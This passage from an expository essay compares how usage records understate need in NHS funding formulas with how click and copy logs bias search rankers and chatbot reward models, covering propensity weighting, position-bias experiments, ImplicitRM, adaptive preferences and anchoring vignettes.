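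Now suppose the old ranker always put item A first and item B second, and their click rates were 50% and 33%. The gap could come entirely from position, entirely from B being less relevant, or from a mixture of the two, and each explanation fits the clicks perfectly. Showing B at the top for some users would separate the two effects, as with the swapped search results earlier.

An item that appears in two positions plays the same role as a patient who lives in two areas. Hager and colleagues show that it is enough for swaps to link all the positions in a chain, so that some item appears in both first and second place, another in both second and third, and so on. Not every item has to appear in every position. Even without swaps, the model can use comparisons between similar items in different positions. These comparisons are less reliable when the model uses many features, because few items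 are then alike in all of them, or when a small difference in features can greatly change the relevance score.

### When the old ranker was already good

Developers have noticed that two-tower models seem to get worse when they train on clicks from a better ranker, which is a problem because companies keep improving their rankers. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) describes the usual explanation, which is that a good ranker puts relevant items at the top, so position becomes a strong clue to relevance. The model can then predict clicks largely from position, without learning much about what makes an item relevant. When developers remove the position effect, they also lose much of what the model learned.

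Hager and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete, because a model with information about both relevance and position should be able to separate their effects. They prove that the old ranker introduces no bias if the model can describe users' behavior exactly and the data meet the conditions for separating the two effects. In their simulations, such a model recovered the true position effects even when the old ranker was as good as possible and never varied its results.

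This approach goes wrong when the model can't describe users' behavior exactly and its errors are related to where the ranker placed items. The most familiar cause is missing information. Suppose the old ranker used a business rule that promoted reliable sellers, but the new model has no data on which sellers are reliable. Reliable sellers' items get more clicks and usually appear at the top. The model will attribute some of those clicks to the top position, so removing the position effect will also remove some of the credit those sellers earned. The mining town lost part of its budget in the same way.

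To test this, Hager and colleagues simulated a million search sessions using data from Microsoft's Bing. The old ranker used all 136 features of each search result, while the new model had only 100. The new model's estimates of the position effects were wrong, and the error grew as the old ranker varied its results less. The error was just as large when the old ranker was set to put the worst results at the top. It therefore comes from any systematic placement that the new model can't explain, whether the old ranker is good or bad.

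Some earlier simulations probably exaggerated the harm from strong rankers. To imitate a strong ranker, researchers had sorted results by experts' relevance ratings, which the available features couldn't fully predict. This gave the old ranker information that the new model lacked. When Hager and colleagues replaced the experts' ratings with a ranker trained on the features, the harm became much smaller. Their results also come from simulations with simple, consistent users, so they identify a cause but don't show how much it matters on a real website.

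Randomizing the order of results helps with both problems, because it gives the model swaps to learn from and weakens the link between position and the information the model lacks. Even a completely random order left some error in the simulations, since a model without the right information still can't describe users correctly. Adding features would reduce that error but leave fewer similar items to compare across positions.

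### What this means for feedback on chatbots

A chatbot developer could treat the user's device the way a search engine treats position. In the earlier example, users found two kinds of answer equally useful, but they mostly read one kind on phones, where copying was awkward. The developer could include the device when training a reward model to predict copying, then score every answer as if the user had a laptop. This should work if people read both kinds of answer on both devices. If they read one kind only on phones, the developer can't tell whether they rarely copied it because of the phone or because it was unhelpful.

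Developers have a large advantage over health economists here. The NHS can't order people to move to another city, but a developer can easily give a random group of users a simpler way to copy an answer. The developer then doesn't have to assume that users who face different obstacles are otherwise alike. Holding an obstacle constant in a reward model is therefore likely to work better than holding supply constant in a funding formula, provided the developer knows about the obstacle and can vary it.

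Sterilization transfers poorly to chatbots. Suppose Hausa speakers copy fewer answers than English speakers. If the model only compares answers to the same request, this difference doesn't matter, because a general tendency to copy less lowers every answer's score equally. If the developer compares satisfaction across languages, setting the difference to zero assumes that both groups are equally satisfied. But the chatbot may really be worse in Hausa, and the adjustment would remove the evidence of that. The same mistake does less harm in the NHS, where sterilization at least gives the underserved group's area a larger budget.

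Training only on the most responsive groups has the same circularity as in England unless the developer has some independent measure of which answers helped. The general practice diagnoses are a better model because they add information from a place where the obstacle is smaller. Similarly, a chatbot's developer could check whether the code it wrote passed the user's tests, which doesn't depend on whether the user pressed a button. The developer would still learn only about people who use the chatbot, and no regression on its logs can estimate what someone without access would have asked.

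## Weighting records by the chance of being recorded

A regression on past use can't count people who never appear in the records. Analysts can instead estimate what share of cases the records include and let each recorded case stand for more than one. In an example from Barr and colleagues, the NHS formula adds £500 to a patient's predicted cost for a diabetes diagnosis, but doctors have diagnosed only 80% of the people with diabetes in that patient's group (people of similar age, sex, deprivation and region). Each diagnosed case would count as £500/0.8 = £625. The extra £125 is for undiagnosed people. It is a quarter of £500 because there is one undiagnosed person for every four diagnosed patients.

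Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a case gets into the records, and each recorded case counts as 1 divided by that probability. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applies the same correction to clicks on search results.

### Why the weights give the right total

Let nᵢ be 1 if person i is ill and 0 otherwise, let pᵢ be the probability that the records include that person if ill, and let rᵢ be 1 if they do. The estimate of total need is

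estimated need = Σ rᵢnᵢ / pᵢ

An ill person with a 40% chance of getting into the records adds 2.5 to the total 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages out to exactly 1. The same is true for any other probability above zero, so the expected value of the estimate is

Σ pᵢnᵢ / pᵢ = Σ nᵢ

This is the true number of ill people, so the estimate is unbiased. It can be too high or too low in a particular year, but it is correct on average.

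In the example of two districts with 1,000 ill people each, the records show 800 patients where 80% of ill people see a doctor and 400 where 40% do. The weighted totals are 800/0.8 and 400/0.4, or 1,000 in each district.

For clicks, the propensity is the chance that a user saw the result. In the earlier pair of search results, 80% of users see the top one and 20% see the lower one. Out of 1,000 users, 240 click the top result and 120 click the lower one. Dividing each count by the result's chance of being seen gives 300 and 600, the numbers who would find each result relevant if everyone saw both.

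Joachims and colleagues use these weights to judge a new ranking from old logs. Their measure adds up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. If the page had only these two results, the existing order would score better on raw clicks, with a total of 480 (240 × 1 + 120 × 2) against 600 for the reverse. The reverse order would score better on weighted clicks, with 1,200 against 1,500.

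The calculation uses only clicked results, so nobody has to decide whether a user didn't click a result because it was irrelevant or because they never saw it, which is the hardest question to answer from a click log.

### What can go wrong

The weights are accurate only if the propensities are accurate. If an analyst believes that 50% of ill people in the second district see a doctor, when the true figure is 40%, the estimate is 400/0.5 = 800 people, a fifth too low. The district would then get 44% of the budget, which is still closer to the correct half than the 33% it would get without weighting. If the analyst made the same relative mistake in the first district, using 100% when the true figure is 80%, both estimates would be 800 and the budget would be split correctly.

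Weighting can't account for people who have no chance of being recorded, because they have no records to weight. Suppose 200 of the ill people in the second district can't reach a doctor at all, and each of the other 800 has a 50% chance of seeing one. The records show 400 patients, as before. If an analyst estimates the propensity by surveying people who sometimes visit a doctor, they will get 50% and conclude that 800 people are ill. That is the correct number for people who can reach a doctor, but it omits the 200 who can't.

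The same limit applies to rankings. In simulations of two-tower models, Hager and colleagues weighted each search result by the inverse of its chance of appearing in a given position. This reduced errors when the old ranker sometimes varied its order, but made no difference when the order never changed. Some error remained in every case because the new model lacked information that the old ranker had used.

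Recorded cases must also resemble the missing ones. The £625 figure assumes that a person with undiagnosed diabetes would cost as much to treat as a diagnosed patient from the same group. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the two probably differ in the stage and severity of their illness. If undiagnosed people would cost only £300 each, the right weight for a diagnosed case would be £575. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the cost of finding and diagnosing these people.

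Joachims and colleagues state this condition more formally, requiring that propensities depend only on what the analyst can observe. For example, a developer might weight thumbs-up ratings by users' country and device, but if users delighted by an answer respond more often than those who merely find it useful, the weighted ratings will still overstate delight.

### Small propensities and unstable estimates

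An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. If N people are ill and each has the same, independent probability p of being recorded, the weighted total has a standard deviation of

√(N(1 − p)/p)

This is roughly the size of a typical error, and it grows quickly as p gets small.

| Chance of being recorded | Average records from 1,000 ill people | Each record counts as | Typical error in the total |
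|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 1.25 people | 16 |
| 40% | 400 | 2.5 people | 39 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 people | 95 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 people | 315 |

In the last row, five extra patients in one year would raise the estimate by 500. A reward model trained on such data would depend heavily on the few users who happened to respond.

The usual remedy is to limit the weights. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) did this when they tested search engine corrections in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, treating any chance of being seen below 10% as 10%. In the last row of the table, this would cut the typical random error to about 31, but the estimate would center on 100 people instead of 1,000. Limiting the weights gives steadier results but undercounts the cases that were hardest to record, which in health care are those of the people with the worst access.

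### Two estimates of undiagnosed disease

Barr and colleagues tried to estimate the share of disease that doctors have diagnosed in each part of England. Their main method starts from deaths. They used linked records for about 1.3 million patients from 2008 to 2020 and looked for people who died of a condition that no doctor had diagnosed, or that a doctor had diagnosed less than a year before. In simplified form,

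undiagnosed cases = yearly deaths among the undiagnosed / their yearly death rate

The records provide the number of deaths, but the death rate among undiagnosed people is unknown. The researchers assumed it was the same as for patients in their first year after diagnosis. If 20 undiagnosed people die of a disease each year, there are 1,000 undiagnosed cases at a death rate of 2%, but 2,000 at a rate of 1%. Most of the other assumptions the researchers tested had little effect on how undiagnosed disease was distributed between areas.

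This method covers 11 conditions, including heart disease, dementia and several cancers. They account for 80% of the NHS spending that analysts could attribute to particular diseases.

For three of the conditions, the researchers also used surveys. The Health Survey for England measures participants' blood pressure and blood sugar. Participants count as undiagnosed if their results indicate high blood pressure or diabetes but they report no diagnosis. For depression and anxiety, the researchers used a mental health questionnaire from another national survey.

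The table compares the two methods in the least and most deprived fifths of areas, among areas where the population's average age is close to the middle of the national range.

| Condition | Undiagnosed, estimated from deaths: least deprived | Most deprived | Undiagnosed, estimated from surveys: least deprived | Most deprived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 23% | 28% | 24% | 20% |
| Depression or anxiety | 37% | 28% | 54% | 59% |
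| High blood pressure | 33% | 31% | 22% | 20% |

For diabetes, the methods give roughly the same overall level but different patterns of underdiagnosis. Estimates based on deaths suggest that underdiagnosis is worse in deprived areas, while those based on surveys suggest that it is worse in affluent ones. Across the country, Barr and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two sets of diabetes estimates. For depression and anxiety, the estimates based on deaths suggest that underdiagnosis is worse in affluent areas, and those based on surveys suggest that it is worse in deprived ones.

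These differences would affect budgets. A diagnosed case of diabetes in the most deprived areas should count for about 7% more than one in the least deprived areas if the weights are based on the estimates from deaths, but about 5% less if they are based on the survey estimates.

Neither source is clearly better. A blood test is more direct evidence of diabetes than a death certificate, but surveys miss people who decline to take part. Deaths without an earlier diagnosis are rare, so the estimates for small groups are uncertain. The researchers also checked whether areas with more undiagnosed disease had more emergency admissions, as they would expect if people were going without treatment. This was true for diabetes, dementia and heart disease, but the relationship was reversed for stroke and chronic lung disease. Stroke may be a special case because many patients get their first diagnosis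 in an emergency.

Combining all 11 conditions, the researchers estimate that missed diagnoses leave between 32% and 41% of the spending each area needs unmet. The weights would be large everywhere, with needed spending at 1.5 to 1.7 times what goes to diagnosed cases. The division of a fixed budget depends only on the differences between areas, which are much smaller. With the estimates from deaths, the largest gain for any area would be 7% and the largest loss 8%, and money would generally move away from deprived areas. Using the survey estimates for the three conditions instead weakens this shift.

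Using no weights would also mean assuming that doctors miss the same share of disease everywhere, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But when two reasonable methods disagree about the direction of a correction, including it can easily make a formula less accurate. Barr and colleagues are therefore right to want more validation before the NHS uses theirs.

### Measuring propensities by changing the order

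Search companies can measure by experiment what the NHS has to estimate from deaths and surveys. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, describe the standard experiment. For a random selection of searches, the company swaps the top result with the one in position k. Because the selection is random, the results that moved are as relevant on average as those that stayed. Any difference in clicks must come from the position, so

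chance of being seen at k / chance of being seen at the top = click rate at k / click rate at the top

If 30% of users click results shown at the top and 12% click the same results after they are moved to fifth place, the ratio is 0.4. A click in fifth place should then count 2.5 times as much as a click at the top.

As in the earlier example of two swapped results, this gives only relative propensities. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out ahead, so relative propensities are enough to compare rankings, but not to count satisfied users.

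Swapping results makes the search engine worse for the people in the experiment, especially when a poor result moves to the top. Joachims and colleagues therefore limit swapping to a small pilot. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it by using experiments that companies already run for other reasons. A company often tests several rankers at once by assigning users to them at random. If one ranker puts a page second and another puts it fifth, chance determines which position a user sees, just as it would in a swap experiment.

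This method requires each ranker to receive the same mix of searches. Random assignment ensures that, but comparing last year's ranker with this year's could give wrong estimates if people now search for different things. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on two working search engines, one for scientific papers and one for files in Google Drive, and found that it estimated propensities better than earlier methods. It works even if the rankers are quite similar, because many small moves between neighboring positions can be combined into an estimate for the whole page.

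Before training, developers can also check whether their logs contain the chain of swaps needed to link all the positions. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) provides a test for this and finds that correcting for more display conditions requires more data.

Health systems rarely get such an opportunity. Oregon's Medicaid lottery was one, but a state can't run a lottery every month for each medical specialty.

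### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Joachims and colleagues tested their method on a working search engine and report that it substantially improved the results. Most other tests have used clicks simulated from a model of how users behave. This is often the same model that the correction assumes, which gives the correction an unfair advantage.

Logs from Baidu, a large Chinese search engine, allow a harder test. They cover more than 1.2 billion searches from April 2022. For about 7,000 queries, experts rated how relevant each result was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers who released the data found that common corrections for position brought almost no benefit. But Hager, Deffayet and colleagues noticed that a random ordering scored higher than any of the models in that study, which suggested that something had gone wrong. They also found that over 20% of the listed documents were placeholders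 with no real content.

They cleaned the data and trained new models on about 1.8 million searches. The table shows the results for one set of models. The ranking score adds up the experts' ratings of the first ten search results, giving more weight to those near the top.

| Method | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Ranking score from experts' ratings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
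| No correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| RegressionEM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Random order | – | 6.69 |
| Keyword matching, with no training on clicks | – | 9.54 |

RegressionEM jointly estimates relevance and the chance of being seen. All three corrections made the models better at predicting clicks. None produced more than a small improvement in the experts' ratings, and inverse propensity weighting made the ranking significantly worse.

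The choice of training method mattered much more than the correction. Models that learned to order whole pages of results, instead of scoring each result separately, reached 8.23 without correction for position. Even these models scored well below BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s. A model trained on clicks with BM25 scores as one of its inputs ranked results worse than BM25 alone.

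Hager and colleagues doubt that the propensities were the problem. Four ways of estimating them gave similar results, and all showed that people pay far more attention to the top of the page. Real users may behave in more complicated ways than the corrections assume. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), which used the same logs, raises this possibility and considers other features of the display, such as an item's height and whether it is a video or an advertisement.

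The test may also be part of the problem. The experts rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates for each query, while the logs cover only the ten that users might have seen. Only about 13% of the queries with expert ratings appear in the training data. The experts may also have wanted different things than the people searching did. In Bradshaw's terms, the expert ratings measured normative need and the clicks measured expressed need, and there is no obvious reason why correcting for position would turn expressed need into normative need.

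These results show that better click prediction is weak evidence of a better ranking, and the same caution applies to reward models. The results come from only one search engine, Baidu, and don't refute the mathematics of weighting.

### Estimating preference and action together

Chatbot developers often don't know the propensities, because nobody has randomized how easy it is to copy an answer. Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to learn both the propensities and users' preferences from the same log. It starts from their formula, in which a recorded copy is the product of preference and action.

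Answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the user likes the answer and whether they are ready to act. Let s be the estimated probability that a user likes an answer and a the estimated probability that they are ready to act. A copied answer must belong to the liked and active group. For an uncopied answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs to each of the other three groups.

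| Group | Recorded as a copy? | Probability if there was no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, user active | Yes | 0 |
| Liked, user passive | No | s(1 − a) / (1 − sa) |
| Disliked, user active | No | (1 − s)a / (1 − sa) |
| Disliked, user passive | No | (1 − s)(1 − a) / (1 − sa) |

ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks, one to estimate s and the other to estimate a. Both take as input a language model's numerical summary of the request and answer. For each answer in the log, let w be the current estimate of the probability that the user liked it, which is 1 if they copied it and s(1 − a)/(1 − sa) if they didn't. The preference network learns by minimizing the average of

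−[w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)]

This pulls each s toward w. The action network's objective has the same form, with a target of 1 after a copy and (1 − s)a/(1 − sa) otherwise. The program recalculates the targets as the estimates improve, so an uncopied answer can count as mostly liked if users seldom copy that kind of answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated copies of three public collections of rated answers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

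| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating uncopied answers as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Inverse propensity weighting did poorly partly because the version tested treated missing feedback as dislike, unlike the version that Joachims and colleagues use. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, though only modestly higher than the best alternative. Other methods had lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

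The researchers also used the reward models to train two chatbots to refuse harmful requests. For one of them, Qwen2.5, 93% of responses on a standard test were safe with ImplicitRM, compared with 91% with the best alternative and 84% when silence counted as dislike. Another language model judged which responses were safe.

### Whether the log can separate preference from action

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's objective is unbiased if its group probabilities are correct. If w is the true probability that a user liked an answer, given the logged data, then averaging w over copied and uncopied cases gives the true probability that the user liked it. Training on w is then equivalent, on average, to training on users' real preferences.

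The theorem is correct, but it assumes a developer already knows most of what they want to find out. Calculating the right group probabilities requires the true values of s and a, and s is the preference the reward model is supposed to learn.

Suppose 20% of users copy a certain kind of answer. That rate would result if 40% of users like it and half of them copy it, or if 80% like it and a quarter of them copy it.

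ImplicitRM's updates don't favor either pair of estimates. With s = 0.4 and a = 0.5, an uncopied answer has a 25% chance of having been liked. The average target for the preference network is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the estimate of s doesn't change. With s = 0.8 and a = 0.25, the chance is 75% and the average target is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, so the estimate doesn't change there either. More data won't help, because every pair of values that multiplies to 0.2 fits the log equally well.

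The proofs also assume that preference and action are independent for any given request and answer. This allows the method to multiply the two probabilities, but it doesn't determine either one. The two networks have the same design and input, and their objectives are symmetric. Swapping their roles would not change the predicted copy rates, so the objective can't determine which network is estimating preference.

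RegressionEM uses nearly the same formulas for search results, with "seen" in place of "active", but its estimate of whether a user saw a result depends only on the position, and its estimate of relevance depends only on the query and the content. This is an important advantage because the model can separate the two, at least up to a constant, when similar pages appear in different positions. ImplicitRM does not divide its inputs this way, so every kind of answer can have its own mixture of preference and action.

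Yet ImplicitRM did well in the experiments, perhaps partly because of how the researchers simulated copying. They took answers with known ratings, classed each as liked or disliked, and hid some of the likes at random. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of producing a copy, whatever its topic.

The problem is much easier when the chance that a user who likes an answer will copy it is the same for all answers. If users copy even the best answers only 25% of the time, and practically everyone likes those answers, then that chance must be about 25%. If users copy another answer 20% of the time, about 80% of them must like it. ImplicitRM doesn't require the chance to be equal for all answers, but networks trained on data where it is equal may still end up close to the right solution.

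The simulation also left out the problem Wang and colleagues use to motivate their method, that people copy good factual answers far more often than good conversation. When the researchers stopped the action network from learning, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.31 to 0.22. They take this as evidence that the chance of acting varies between answers. It could also mean that the frozen network was stuck at a poor estimate.

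On real logs, a developer could use the user's device to separate liking from copying, as long as phone and laptop users have similar tastes. But the device would not show whether users like factual answers more than conversation, because the kind of answer affects both liking and copying. To make that comparison, the developer would have to ask some of the users who copied nothing whether they liked the answer.

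## Measuring need without relying on use

Researchers use regression and weighting to try to correct records of use. They can instead measure need directly by testing people's blood, asking whether they went without care, or counting deaths that good care could have prevented. These methods cover many people whom clinics never see. But what people know about their health and what they hope for also depend on the care available to them, so some direct measures still partly reflect access.

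### Tests, questions and deaths

A nurse who visits a random sample of homes and measures blood pressure will find illness in people who have never seen a doctor. The main drawback is cost, because researchers need a large sample to learn much about a small area. Suppose each of the two districts has 10,000 residents, of whom 1,000 are ill, and nurses test 500 people in each. The estimated number of ill people would typically be off by about 130 in each district, and the estimated difference between the districts by about 190. The survey would be precise enough to cast doubt on the gap of 400 in the treatment records, but too rough for setting budgets.

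Asking people whether they went without care is much cheaper. In 2024 an average of 3.4% of people across 28 countries reported going without medical care because of cost, distance or waiting times, according to the OECD's *Unmet needs for healthcare*. That was up from 2.7% in 2019, mainly because of longer waits. The share was under 1% in Germany and 12.1% in Greece. People in the poorest fifth were 2.5 times as likely to report unmet need as those in the richest fifth.

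These figures depend heavily on whom the analyst counts. EU Reporter's *3.6% experience unmet needs for medical care in 2024* gives 21.9% for Greece, because it leaves out people who said they needed no care. If both Greek figures come from the same survey, only about 55% of Greeks said they needed care. The same calculation gives 69% for Finland and 76% for Estonia. Greeks may be healthier, or they may be less likely to say they need care they don't expect to get. BHAS, the statistics agency of Bosnia and Herzegovina, warns in its notes on this measure that social norms and expectations may affect the answers.

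People who don't know they are ill will also say they needed no care. This is one reason 3.4% looks so small beside Barr and colleagues' estimate that missed diagnoses leave at least 32% of needed spending unmet in every part of England.

Death records include people who never saw a doctor or answered a survey. OECD's *Healthcare quality improving but financial pressures rise* (2025) reports that in 2023 more than three million people under 75 in OECD countries died of causes that better prevention or health care could have avoided. But death records come too late to help the people who died, and they show little about conditions such as arthritis that seldom kill. Death rates also depend on much besides medicine, so an area with many fatal car crashes may need safer roads more than it needs doctors.

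### What the York review found missing

The English NHS has long used death rates to adjust its budgets for unmet need, though it acknowledges that the evidence for this is weak. It therefore paid for a review by health economists at the University of York. Aragón Aragón and colleagues screened 1,055 papers, mostly by title, and read 35 closely.

Evidence of unmet need had to meet four requirements. It had to show that a defined population had unmet need, that health care could meet that need, and whether the obstacle was a shortage of services or something that kept people from using them. It also had to provide a proxy that officials could put into a formula. A good proxy tracks need, varies between areas, is easy to update and is hard to manipulate. Waiting times fail the last test because hospitals can influence them.

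No paper met more than two of the four requirements. Researchers had done the most work on the first and the least on the last, partly because few had budget formulas in mind. The review also found that high need and unmet need can have different patterns, so counting sick people is not enough to show where need is unmet. In one study of palliative care for lung cancer, the characteristics of an area's population predicted how much care people needed but not how much of that need went unmet. In another, on hip and knee replacements, unmet need varied systematically between populations.

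Counting unmet need can change each area's share of a budget even if unmet need per person is the same everywhere. Suppose two areas with equal populations have measured needs of £1,000 and £2,000 per person, and each also has £500 of unmet need per person. Adding the £500 to both raises the first area's share of the budget from 33% to 37.5%.

The reviewers thought the best proxy available at the time was the difference between the years of life an area loses to early death and the number expected from its spending and need, though they called it crude. They saw more promise in surveys that collect blood samples and link the results to each person's medical records, which would show both the illness and the treatment. The review took only four months and covered mainly British studies, so it may have missed useful work. Barr and colleagues have since estimated undiagnosed disease from deaths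 and from surveys, but the two methods give different results about which areas are worse off.

### Kerala and Bihar

Self-reports of illness can rank places in the reverse order of their actual health. The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known example in *Health* (2002). Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy of any Indian state, yet its people reported by far the most illness. Bihar had very poor schools and medical services, and its people reported among the least. When Sen compared Kerala with the United States disease by disease, Americans reported even more illness. A planner who believed these answers would rank Bihar the healthiest of the three and the United States the sickest.

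Sen's explanation was that people with schooling and doctors learn to recognize illness, while people surrounded by untreated disease may think their symptoms are normal. So reported illness rises with access, as recorded use does. He made an exception for pain and other sensations, because nobody can overrule the patient about those.

In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2022) compared national surveys from the 1950s to 2014. They found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar, even though the surveys' definition of illness changed.

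Comparisons between individuals seem to contradict Sen. In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues found that Indians with no education reported more illness than the most educated. We would expect this if the answers were accurate, and the researchers called for a less dismissive view of self-reports. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that poorer people reported more illness in the 2014 survey.

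But survey answers can correctly show which group is sicker and still greatly understate the difference. Suppose 40% of poor people and 20% of rich people are ill, and that half of the ill poor recognize their illness, compared with 80% of the ill rich. The survey will show illness in 20% of the poor and 16% of the rich. The poor are actually twice as likely to be ill, but they will appear only 25% more likely.

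Comparing answers with medical tests is a better check. Onur and Velamuri did this for high blood pressure and lung disease in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (2018), and found that people's own reports substantially understated both. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* cites evidence that gaps between rich and poor in developing countries tend to be wider for malnutrition and death than for self-reported health. Sen's mechanism therefore seems real, though it isn't strong enough to reverse every comparison.

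### Wanting only what is available

People's wants can also adapt to their circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his preference is a poor reason to exclude him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

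LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, an adaptive preference forms unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He defines it by how it formed, without any standard of what is good for the person. Sen describes a similar process and worries that people who have long been deprived will seem content even though they lack things like health and schooling.

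The woman in the earlier example, who uses a pharmacy because she has no clinic, might tell an interviewer that the pharmacy suits her fine. The missing clinic could have caused both her answer and her visits, so an analyst who took their agreement as confirmation that she prefers the pharmacy could be wrong.

Some preferences of this kind should be taken seriously. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference shows whether it is. Someone who can no longer run and comes to love chess has not necessarily fooled herself. An interviewer could ask the woman whether she would still choose the pharmacy if a clinic opened next door. Her appraisal may also have adapted, so it would be more informative to let her use a clinic for a few months and then ask.

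### Anchoring vignettes

Some differences in self-reports arise because people use the same scale differently, as when one person rates their health "good" and another in the same health chooses "fair". In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) propose measuring this difference with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people. Respondents rate themselves and then the fictional people on the same scale. Because the fictional people's health is the same for every respondent, differences in how respondents rate it show how they use the scale.

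In this invented example, two women, Ana and Bea, rate their health from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ana can't climb stairs, and Bea tires after walking a mile.

| | Own health | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a well-served district | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Woman in a poorly served district | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The second woman gives herself the higher rating. But the first considers herself healthier than Bea, while the second puts herself between Ana and Bea, so the first woman is probably healthier. If each woman merely shifts and stretches the scale, a simple formula corrects for it:

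corrected health = (own rating − Ana's rating) / (Bea's rating − Ana's rating)

This puts Ana at 0 and Bea at 1 for everyone. The first woman scores 2 and the second 0.5.

King and colleagues tried the method in parts of China and Mexico by asking people how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Comparing the answers with the vignettes reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of a fictional man who can't vote and "suffers in silence". They also compared eyesight in China and Slovakia. An eye chart showed that the Slovaks saw better, the raw self-ratings showed the opposite, and the corrected ratings agreed with the chart.

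The correction assumes that people rate themselves by the same standard they use for the fictional people, and that everyone understands each description in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of mobility and cognition. Both failed in comparisons between countries. Within countries, the second assumption generally held in Africa (except in Tanzania) but not in Asia (except in India). Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, agree that the assumptions often fail, and have tried replacing the text with pictures.

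Vignettes are therefore safer for comparing people within one country than for the international comparisons that made them famous. Even when both assumptions hold, the method corrects only for differences in the standards people use to rate their health. A man with undiagnosed high blood pressure who feels well will rate his health above a fictional patient's, and adjusting the scale will not reveal his illness.

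A chatbot developer could apply the method to star ratings by having every user rate the same few sample answers. The method is less necessary for side-by-side comparisons, because a generous rater and a harsh one can still agree on which answer is better.

### Asking Twitter users what they want to see

Online platforms can also ask people what they want instead of inferring it from clicks. In a Twitter audit published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how much difference this makes. They collected posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for each participant, along with the latest posts from accounts the participant followed, and asked which ones the participant wanted to see.

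Twitter's ranking favored posts that were angry or hostile to political opponents. Readers said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked. When Milli and colleagues reordered the collected posts by readers' stated preferences, the new ranking contained less anger and hostility. But it also showed people fewer posts from the other side, which could reinforce echo chambers.

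This drawback shows how a stated preference can differ from need. People may benefit from reading opponents they would rather avoid, just as patients may benefit from a test they would rather skip. The reordering also used only posts already in one of the two feeds, so it couldn't reveal a wish for anything else.

### How stable the answers are

Stated preferences would be poor evidence if people made up their answers on the spot, and many answers do change. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people to choose between two options, then repeated the question a few minutes later, after some similar ones. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. In a 1948 American election study, the figure was between 11% and 33%. Rewriting flawed questions made no significant difference.

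If 23% of people change their answer when asked again, everybody could have a settled preference but report it wrongly 13% of the time. It could also be that 46% of people answer at random and the rest always give the same answer. In the first case, repeating the question helps a lot, since the majority of three answers would be right about 95% of the time. In the second, it only identifies the people who have no preference. Asking twice can't separate the two explanations, but asking four times could, because about 8% of people would split their answers evenly in the first case and 17% in the second.

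Jenke and King believe that most people have real preferences, partly because decades of surveys have produced consistent findings about public opinion. They attribute much of the instability in people's answers to randomness, which makes differences in preference look smaller than they are. If 70% of people prefer answer A and everyone errs 13% of the time, only about 65% will choose A. A reward model trained on those choices would still rank A first but would underestimate its lead.

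Some changes in people's answers are more than noise. In the kidney study described earlier, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session, and the models differed more as more time passed between sessions. Some participants came to consider fewer features of the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern. Trained models had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and the error rates grew over time. Participants were also slightly less consistent when they took longer to answer, even after allowing for difficulty, so a slow answer isn't necessarily a well-considered one.

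Asking users to rate advice again after a week gives them time to find out whether it worked. If a user's rating changes, the developer has to decide which rating to train on. The later one is better if the user has learned something since the first, but no better if the user was just tired on one of the two days.

### Experts, simulated people and outcomes

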